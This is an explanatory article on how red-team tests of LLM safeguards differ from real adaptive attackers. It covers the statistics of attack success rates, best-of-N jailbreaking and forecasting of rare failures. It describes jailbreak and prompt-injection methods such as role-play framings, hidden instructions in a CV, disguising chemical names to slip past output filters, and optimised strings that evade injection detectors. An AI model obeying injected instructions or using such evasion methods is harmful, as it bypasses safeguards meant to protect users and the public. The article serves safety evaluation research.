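# Red-team tests and real attackers: why AI models that pass safety tests can still be broken

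## What a red-team test measures and what an attacker does

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can help with almost anything people write about, including things their developers don't want anyone to get help with, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which include training that makes a model refuse, filters on what users send and what the model returns, and rules on who may hold an account. Developers and outside specialists test these safeguards by attacking them with the owner's consent, which is called red-teaming. Many people take a good result as evidence that a model is hard to misuse. The strength of that evidence depends on what the testers did and how closely it resembles what a hostile person would do.

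### How a model comes to refuse

After its main training, in which it learns to predict text, a model has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with desired answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Formally, training minimises the average over all examples of −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the desired answer, and π is the probability the model assigns to it. To teach refusal, developers mix in harmful prompts whose desired answer is a refusal. They need only a few such examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of harmful prompts safely.

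That formula has no term for harm. Training makes the model more likely to refuse prompts that resemble the harmful examples, and the resemblance depends on whatever features the network picked up. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes needless refusals to this, because models learn to associate refusal with wording in the harmful examples, even harmless wording. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a model that should decline to explain how to shoot someone but should still answer "Where can I shoot a good photo?" In that paper's experiments, training on the reasons for refusing without the stock refusal sentence reduced false refusals and left safety about the same.

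Both studies concern harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. An attacker looks for the opposite error, in which the model answers a harmful request phrased without the usual cues. Better training methods help, but *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three of them on three small open models and found that none simultaneously spread refusal across many components of the network, preserved general ability and left the behaviour easy to correct.

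### What filters add

Refusal training is imperfect, so some developers add separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a pair built at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the answer as the model produces it and can stop it partway. So a disguised request that gets past the first filter may still be caught by the second. Anthropic lists classifiers among its safeguards for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, along with safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a prompt that trips these classifiers gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

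A filter could stop every attack by blocking everything, but a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless but close to the forbidden ones, and calls this a safety margin. A writer for Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, set off the filter by asking "What is protein?", though the same question later got a normal answer. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce such errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the earlier one.

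### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a mild example from *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), a user claims to be a film director who needs a realistic scene and puts the real request inside that story.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone who hides instructions in material that the model will read on the user's behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the application. This can work because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them.

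Goel and colleagues follow a draft international standard that treats jailbreaking as a special case of prompt injection, but in a 2024 blog post the programmer Simon Willison had already objected to confusing the two. The distinction is useful in practice because they differ in who is attacking and who gets hurt.

The jailbreaks that worry developers most are universal ones, which defeat the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. A harmful project usually has several steps, and someone with a universal jailbreak doesn't need a new method for each. Whether a system has a universal jailbreak can depend on how researchers define "universal". Sharma and colleagues require success on a majority of the target questions in a field. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require more than 75%. Cunningham and colleagues gave their testers eight questions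 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against one version of their filters, the testers found five attacks that each got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight as full as an unprotected model's.

### A static test, step by step

In a static test, the testers choose the attacks before they examine the defence and do not adapt them to it. The benchmark that Goel and colleagues built for MLCommons, an industry association, follows the usual procedure. The testers first send the model 1,200 unaltered prompts in twelve hazard categories. A program then rewrites each prompt with publicly known techniques, such as role-play framings, encodings and translation into less common languages, and sends the rewritten versions to the model. A second language model, the judge,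 receives each answer with the original prompt and labels the answer as violating or not. The main measure, the "Resilience Gap", is the share of safe answers without attacks minus the share under attack. All 39 models MLCommons tested did worse under attack than on the unaltered prompts.

Most tests report an attack success rate, but studies calculate it in different ways. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, define it as the share of all inputs that succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that published rates usually give the share of harmful goals achieved, using each study's own rule for combining attempts. If a tester tries each of ten goals a hundred times and succeeds once on each, the success rate is 1% of attempts, but 100% of goals if one success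 is enough to count a goal as achieved.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published example of this confusion, a study that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if any of 392 sampled answers per goal succeeded, while the older one had only one answer per goal. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

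The judge also introduces error. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. The list of goals can also be faulty. One well-known set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

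If the testers do all of this well and the model passes, they have shown that the judge counted few or no successes with these goals, these attacks and this configuration of the system. Timm and colleagues, who work at the non-profit FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine into more than 100 million variants. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed combinations against four leading models. They deliberately left out every method that searches against a live target and adjusts to its responses. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, yielded no universal jailbreak, but the group does not call them secure on that basis. A failed test is more informative, since one working attack proves that a vulnerability exists.

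### The attacker's loop

Adaptive attackers, who design or revise an attack in light of the defence and its responses, use those omitted methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods' common structure as a loop. The attacker proposes an input, observes the response, scores how close it came to the goal, and revises the input for the next round. A person can run this loop by trial and error, or software can run it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with seed prompts, uses a language model to vary their wording, structure or context, scores the target's answers, and keeps the variants that are more successful or novel.

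As that example shows, red-teaming can also be adaptive, and much of the best red-teaming is. The important difference is between fixed attacks and attacks that respond to the defence. Responding starts with learning how the defence works. Testers working with Cunningham and colleagues studied Anthropic's earlier filters and noticed that the output filter examined answers without the questions. They got the model to give sensitive chemicals innocent names, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. A list of attacks drawn up before anyone had looked at the filter would have included this one only by luck. Anthropic responded with a classifier that assesses question and answer together. Such disguises can also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack of this general type and to 32% under another.

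In a static test, a refusal only counts toward the final result, but an attacker can use it as feedback to learn which wording triggered it and how close the attempt came to succeeding.

The number of attempts matters even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts mentioned above, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, fifty times each with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, using one answer per prompt and a different judge, had reported 31%. Many of those prompts were innocuous, so neither number is a good measure of danger, but the gap between them shows that repeating a prompt can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success.

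An attacker may also care about only one of the goals a test averages over, and can pursue it on whichever model has the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated that finding a universal jailbreak with its own tools would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000, if one exists at all, for the two most resistant models.

Finally, a test ends when the list or the budget runs out, but an attacker can continue until they succeed, lose patience or run out of money, or until the provider notices through monitoring after release and closes the account. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no one in their bounty programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions, but that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same filters, with substantial effort and automated tools.

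### Access, secrecy and the threat model

Security engineers write a threat model, which states what they assume an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. An attack success rate has a definite meaning only relative to a threat model, and Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies often leave theirs vague.

A threat model includes the attacker's level of access, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker with the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can inspect the model's internal states and calculate how each change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. An attacker with output scores can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. An attacker with text only sees the finished answer, as an ordinary chatbot user does. Less access makes it harder to find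 an attack, though perhaps by less than one would expect. Nasr and colleagues found that attacks calculated from the weights are unreliable on language models, and they generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. An attacker can also develop a jailbreak on an open model and then try it on a closed one.

That the attacker knows the defence's design is a separate assumption. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Designs leak, and attackers can infer a good deal by probing. Developers also publish details of their designs. Anthropic, for example, has listed in detail which kinds of hacking request Fable 5's classifiers should block. Nasr and colleagues adopt Kerckhoffs's principle and also assume the attacker has a large computing budget, because they don't consider a defence strong if a day's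 work on rented processors can break it.

This standard may be too strict for judging how many attackers a commercial product deters. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are not experts, and a filter that stops them is worth having, as Nasr and colleagues accept. But developers built the strictest safeguards to stop people seeking weapons of mass destruction, who may be few and determined. The demanding threat model seems right for them, and Nasr and colleagues applied it when they attacked twelve published defences a second time.

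A static test estimates how well a model withstands the attacks the test's designers chose. A medical trial's result can carry over to new patients if they resemble those in the trial, and a disease does not change its course because a drug has passed a trial. But an attacker who learns which attacks a model withstands can use others. This raises the question of what a pass implies about attackers who were not in the test.

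## Why a low success rate on known attacks does not limit an attacker

A static test measures an average over the attacks its designers chose, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. To put this in symbols, let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a particular system, and let D be the distribution from which the testers drew their attacks. If they run n attacks, the measured success rate estimates

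average rate = E[s(a)] for a drawn from D ≈ (number of successes) / n.

Security depends on a different quantity:

worst case = max s(a), over every input a that the attacker can find and send.

If the attacker can also use the tested attacks, their best attack must succeed at least as often as the tested attacks do on average. The test therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case, but no upper bound. If a system blocks all but one of a million attacks and the remaining one always works, the average success rate is 0.0001%, but the worst case is 100%. The worst case includes only attacks the attacker can find, so it depends on their skill and budget. A weakness that nobody could discover with realistic effort does no harm.

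### Training against the worst case

Researchers worked out much of this theory on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, which an attacker can fool by changing the pixels slightly. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined the true adversarial risk L as the average loss (a measure of error) when every picture receives the most damaging change allowed. Nobody can usually compute L, so researchers report a substitute, L̂, the average loss under one particular attack method. L̂ is never larger than L, because the method may miss the most damaging change. Uesato and colleagues call the difference obscurity:

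obscurity = L − L̂.

A defence can score well because it has few weaknesses or because the test attack fails to find the ones it has. One published defence removed noise from each picture before classifying it. It kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but its accuracy fell to 0% under a stronger attack by Uesato and colleagues.

A developer who wants a low L can try to train for it directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as

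min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss on a single picture, θ is the model's weights, x is a picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture from a set S of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that causes the largest loss, and the outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep even that loss small. In adversarial training, the developer alternates between the two. A search program changes each picture by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, brings the total change back inside S if it has gone too far, and repeats. The developer then adjusts the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly and runs the search again with the new weights.

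If the whole expression gets close to zero, then almost no change in S fools the network. This guarantee requires the search to find something close to the true maximum. For several pictures, Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the search missed no far worse change. The guarantee also requires the attacker to stay inside S.

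Language models have no obvious S. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that researchers almost always let an attacker send a language model any text, since any text might produce a violation. The attacker can, for example, adopt a persona or spread a request over several messages. There is also no formal loss function for "harmful" that a program could maximise. So developers often train against attacks that have already succeeded. The inner maximum is then taken over a list of those attacks, and the guarantee covers only that list. Resistance to other attacks depends on how well the model generalises.

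### What zero successes in 3,000 trials establishes

Suppose a system resists all n attacks in a static test. If each attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons because a complication that hasn't happened in a series of patients may still happen to the next one. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no complications at all.

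With 3,000 trials and no successes, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That sounds reassuring. But if the true rate is 0.1% and an attacker makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A system that would probably break within a thousand attempts can therefore still get a perfect score on a fairly large test. A short program can send that many prompts, unless the provider notices and closes the account first.

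The 63% assumes the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, so it is not a forecast, and the true rate may be much lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against carrying a 95% upper bound into further calculations to be cautious. They recommend using the whole range of plausible rates, weighted by what one already knows. If the tester starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is about 25%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard starting point, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, and the probability is then about 13%. They also note that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting results, and here the results differ by a factor of almost two. Both probabilities would be too high for someone trying to prevent a model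 from helping with a mass-casualty weapon.

### An attacker who uses different attacks

All of these numbers assume that the attacker draws from D, the same distribution as the testers. If the attacker instead draws from another distribution, D′, and no attack is more than c times as likely under D′ as under D, then the success rate under D′ is at most c times the rate under D. So the bound is still useful after a small change in the mix of attacks. With c = 2, it rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%, but with c = 1,000 it rises to 100% and excludes nothing. If D′ includes a method that the testers never used, no finite c meets the condition.

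More trials don't solve this problem. Three million failed attacks instead of three thousand would lower the bound on the success rate under D to 0.0001%, but would give no information about methods outside D.

The bound can also allow many successful attacks within the tested family. For example, FAR.AI's 1,000 random jailbreak combinations came from more than 100 million possible ones. Even if they were a fair sample and none was universal, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks per 100 million combinations.

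An adaptive attacker changes D′ after each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where k is the number of attempts, does not account for this because it treats every attempt as an independent draw with the same p.

### Requests that never break

The same formula can also exaggerate the danger. It uses a single p, but a test's success rate is an average over many harmful requests, and attacks succeed much more easily on some requests than on others. The table shows the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once, for three imaginary systems with the same average success rate of 0.1% per attempt.

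| How the 0.1% average arises | 1 attempt per request | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request breaks 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One request in 10 breaks 1% of the time, the rest never | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10% |
| One request in 1,000 always breaks, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single-attempt test can't distinguish these systems. When success rates vary, putting their average into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ never underestimates the true figure, because the curve flattens as p rises. Additional attempts mostly go to requests where the attack has already succeeded or never will.

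*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of its model in which some requests never break under a given attack. A hard filter, for example, might block them every time. If a fraction π of requests never break, the success rate levels off at 1 − π as the number of attempts increases.

Showing that a request belongs to that fraction is difficult. After 100 failed attempts on one request, the success rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. π also describes only one attack against one system, so a request that never breaks under random misspellings might break immediately under a well-chosen disguise.

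The right formula also depends on whose risk is being measured. Someone who wants the answer to one particular request cares about the success rate for that request. A provider wants to know whether anything harmful will get out, and it faces attempts spread over many requests. If each attempt picks a request at random, the average rate is the right value for p. A provider of the third system in the table has little reason to worry about most requests, but would see its first failure after about a thousand random attempts.

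Repeated attempts must also differ from one another to improve an attacker's chances. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) identifies only two sources of difference: randomness in how the attacker encodes the request and randomness in the target or its defence. If a system always returns the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt a thousand times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once.

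### How success grows with the number of attempts

Most chatbots have some randomness in their answers, and attackers can easily add more to their prompts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested whether this alone could get harmful answers. They took 159 harmful requests and made variants by scrambling letters, changing capitals at random and adding small typing errors. For each request, they sent new variants until one got a harmful answer or they reached 10,000. People checked the answers that an automatic judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, and to 78% after up to 10,000 variants each. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure rose from 0% to 50%.

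The method uses no knowledge of how the defence works, and many of its successes came early. On GPT-4o, 100 variants per request were enough to succeed on about half of the requests, at a total cost of $9. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time. The variants were prompts on which the model sometimes failed, and the attack succeeded by sampling many of them.

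They found that the share of requests broken after N attempts, written ASR, roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ a·N⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that they fitted for each model. When ASR is close to 1, the left side is approximately the share of requests that still hold out. With b = 0.3, for example, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to halve that share. Using only the first 1,000 attempts on each text request, the researchers predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They tended to predict too little success for the models that turned out weakest.

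This is a slower curve than the repeated-attempt formula would suggest. For any single request with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that individual requests did behave this way. The power law appears only in the average, and the cause is a group of very resistant requests. Suppose that near zero, the density of requests with success probability p is about C·pᵇ⁻¹. For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, so the share of requests still unbroken is approximately

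∫ e⁻ᵏᵖ · C·pᵇ⁻¹ dp = C·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ,

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Easy requests soon drop out, and from then on the average depends on how many requests have tiny success probabilities. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group. Every request broke within the budget, and its success rose faster than a power law.

A tester therefore needs to estimate the spread of these probabilities. Feng and colleagues tried each request 100 times, fitted a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) to the results, and extrapolated. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler calculation, which used each request's observed share of successes as its true rate, was off by 12 points. It usually predicted too little success because it set the rate to zero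 for any request that failed all 100 times.

They also found that an attack's ranking can change with the number of attempts allowed. On GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a specially trained attack when each had one attempt per request, but did better by the fifteenth attempt. A developer who uses single-attempt results to decide which attack to worry about may choose the wrong one.

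The exact form of the curve is in dispute. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that it isn't a clean power law, because the exponent drifts as N grows. In Biroli's model, requests' typical barriers follow a bell curve, so fewer requests are extremely resistant than a power law requires. At large budgets, the share of unbroken requests then falls faster than any fixed exponent would predict. Biroli fitted the model on up to 100 variants per request and extrapolated to 10,000 for open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial systems. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to a small test may underestimate what a large budget achieves. The exact form matters less to a defender than the fact that all these curves assume independent attempts. Biroli states that the model does not describe iterative attacks, in which the attacker revises each attempt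 in light of the last.

Repetition also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones, a set of 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sampled answers to unchanged requests. The requests appeared to succeed on every goal when the check looked only for refusal phrases, on 50% of goals when a language model graded the answers, and on 42% in an informal manual review. Much of the apparent danger therefore came from measurement error, but unchanged requests still succeeded on a large share of goals.

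### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Best-of-N forecasts need some successes, but developers of a strong system may see none, yet expect it to handle millions of times as many prompts as they tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by replacing each test prompt's yes-or-no result with its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model has refused every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. A researcher with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear.

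The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. For a wide class of distributions, the upper tail of such scores approaches a standard shape called a Gumbel tail. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, this means that for large n

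log(1/n) ≈ A·Q(n) + B,

which is a straight line in log n. The researchers fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to the number of prompts they expect after release.

A made-up example shows what the line implies. Suppose the best prompt in a hundred gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the best in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. On a Gumbel tail, each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds again, giving 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts should therefore work about once in 60 tries, although the best prompt in the test of a thousand would almost certainly have looked like a failure.

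From the forecast tail, Jones and colleagues also compute the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of n prompts gets a harmful answer when each receives a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Many small probabilities can add up to a large one, even if no single prompt is dangerous.

The test of the method used up to 100,000 model-written prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to estimate the success probability of the strongest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been badly off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments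 measured the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence. A smaller, more realistic experiment looked for a key word anywhere in sampled answers. In 75% of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the strongest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These results help a developer decide whether a clean test is large enough, but they rest on several assumptions. The ten highest scores have to be representative of the tail, and ten is a small sample. The largest forecasts the researchers could check covered a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while popular chatbots would need a far larger one. Above all, the test prompts and the later prompts must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that they study attackers who don't adapt, and that real attackers may. The method can therefore forecast how much the risk grows as the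 same kind of attack becomes more frequent, but it can't forecast a new kind of attack.

### Overfitting to known attacks

A safeguard can overfit to a public list of jailbreaks, which means it learns to block those examples but fails to learn the general pattern. If developers train on the list, a low success rate on the same attacks mostly shows that the training worked on those examples.

Developers can overfit to a test without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a filter, each of which lets through 5% of attacks, and tests each on 100 attacks from a public list. If their scores vary independently, there is a 53% chance that at least one version will let through no more than one attack. The developer then releases that version with a measured rate of 1% or less, though its true rate is still 5%. Rerunning the public attacks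 won't reveal the mistake, but testing on new ones would.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. In the equation from Uesato and colleagues, L̂ = L − obscurity, so a developer can lower the measured risk L̂ either by reducing the true risk L or by increasing obscurity and leaving L unchanged. The score alone doesn't show which of these happened. Obscurity can increase without anyone acting in bad faith, because ordinary training and selection favour whatever lowers the score.

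Nasr and colleagues report that evaluations of language-model defences commonly reuse fixed sets of known jailbreaks, each of which worked on some earlier model when it was published. One defence they examined, RPO, adds protective text optimised against previously generated attacks to the prompt. They conclude that such careful tuning can block a fixed set of inputs but doesn't generalise beyond it.

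A defence can even overfit to the judge, the language model that grades the test. Rando and colleagues describe an output filter that resembles the judge. It removes the answers the judge would mark as harmful and tends to miss the same harmful answers the judge misses. In the extreme case, the defence uses the judge itself as the filter and gets a perfect score by definition.

### Whether varied training generalises

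Defenders can reasonably reply that a model trained on enough different attacks might learn to recognise the harmful request underneath them, since most machine learning involves training on examples and performing well on new ones. The model could then resist jailbreaks that were missing from its training. Mądry and colleagues make a related point when they describe training against several attack methods as a better approximation of the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that any allowed attack could cause.

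There is some evidence that a defence can learn more than the wording of known attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. In one experiment, the defence was trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, and still rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. It rejected 96.58% after training on plain requests and two families of jailbreak together, 98.32% after training only on jailbreaks written by people, and 97.18% after training only on jailbreaks optimised by a program.

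Research on image classifiers supports the same conclusion. Uesato and colleagues attacked five defences, and accuracy fell below 10% for four of them. Only adversarial training of the kind that Mądry and colleagues proposed stayed near its original 47%. Its developers had searched anew for the most damaging change at every training step instead of relying on a stored list. Still, 47% is a modest score, and the attackers were limited to tiny changes to the pixels. Rando and colleagues mention an argument for expecting language models to be easier to defend, which is that a safeguard against jailbreaks only has to prevent a certain behaviour in every context, while an image classifier has to give the correct label each time.

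The AttentionSwitch experiment changed what the defence had seen in training, but the attacker still used methods from established families. A 96.44% rejection rate also offers less protection if attackers can try again. If each attempt independently had a 3.56% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time, although variation between requests could make that figure much lower.

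A fair test of generalisation would freeze the defence and then use attack families invented afterwards. If the new attacks succeed about as often as the old ones, the defence generalises. A large gap would suggest overfitting. Leaving one known family out of training is easier and worth doing, but it provides weaker evidence because known jailbreaks often borrow from one another and the developers have usually seen all of them.

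The testers would also need to measure how success grows with effort. They could let skilled attackers study the defence, give them a large budget, and plot the share of requests broken against attempts or money spent. If the curve levels off well below 100% even when the attackers change methods, some requests may be out of reach for attackers with that budget. If each new method makes the curve climb again, the earlier plateau showed only the limit of the old method. The judge of whether an attack succeeded would have to be independent of the defence, and people would have to check the successes.

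Nasr and colleagues tried something close to this on twelve defences, three of which (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) had been trained on attack examples.

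## Published defences attacked a second time

Researchers who study image classifiers have long attacked published defences a second time, with knowledge of how they work. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who didn't know a detector existed, one who knew everything about it, including its trained parameters, and one who knew how it was built but had to practise on a copy. Six of the ten methods did much worse than people had believed even against the unaware attacker, and all ten failed when the attacker targeted them.

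One of these detectors was a classifier retrained with an extra category for altered pictures. It caught 98.5% of handwritten digits altered to fool the original classifier. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier. The attack succeeded every time, and the alterations were only about 10% larger on average.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven of them worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, the calculation that shows which change to a picture increases the classifier's error fastest. Pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, but the usual search couldn't find them. For example, some defences pass each picture x through a clean-up step g before the classifier f sees it, and g has no usable gradient. Since g changes the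 picture only slightly, the attacker can leave it in place when running the system but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned picture g(x).

With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set for an attacker. The accuracy of the six under attack fell to between 0% and 9%. The other two defences tested used forms of adversarial training, and the claims Mądry and colleagues had made for theirs held up. The study left out two defences that came with mathematical proofs.

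By 2020 many designers were running their own adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests and got around all of them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the researchers concluded that a person has to tailor the attack to each one. So when designers report that a defence survived an adaptive attack, how convincing the report is depends on how much effort went into the attack.

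Of the 32 defences in these three studies, 30 broke at least in part. The attackers chose which defences to examine, so this isn't the failure rate of defences in general.

### The first attacks on language-model defences

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) applied the approach to chatbots. One target was R2D2, a model that its developers had trained to resist GCG, an automated search that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request. The researchers wrote a prompt template, sometimes adapted to the target, and then varied a suffix at random, keeping changes that made a compliant answer more likely. The attack had a 100% success rate on R2D2, as judged by GPT-4. R2D2 was very sensitive to prompts containing worked examples, a different weakness from the one its training addressed.

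Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, turned to prompt injection. They tested eight defences on AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or payment systems on a user's behalf. Three of the defences tried to detect injections. Four changed the text the model received, for instance by adding a warning or repeating the user's request, and one retrained the model on failed attacks. The researchers assumed full access to the agent and the defence, and searched for a string that, placed next to the injected instruction, made the agent likely to use the attacker's tool. Against a detector they minimised a combined loss,

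α × (loss for steering the agent) + (1 − α) × (loss for looking harmless to the detector),

where α sets the balance between the two aims. One detector had caught 61% of the original injections. Against the new ones it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other.

Each of the eight defences failed against adaptive attacks in more than half of the test cases. The original static injections had succeeded only 9% of the time against the undefended agent built from Llama 3 8B, far less often than the adaptive attacks did against the same agent with a defence.

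The study also separates the effect of adapting an attack to a defence from the effect of running a search. One defence paraphrases outside text before the agent reads it. Strings optimised against the undefended Llama agent succeeded 8% of the time once the paraphraser was added, while strings optimised to get past the paraphraser succeeded 54%. The gap was smaller on the other agent (53% and 79%).

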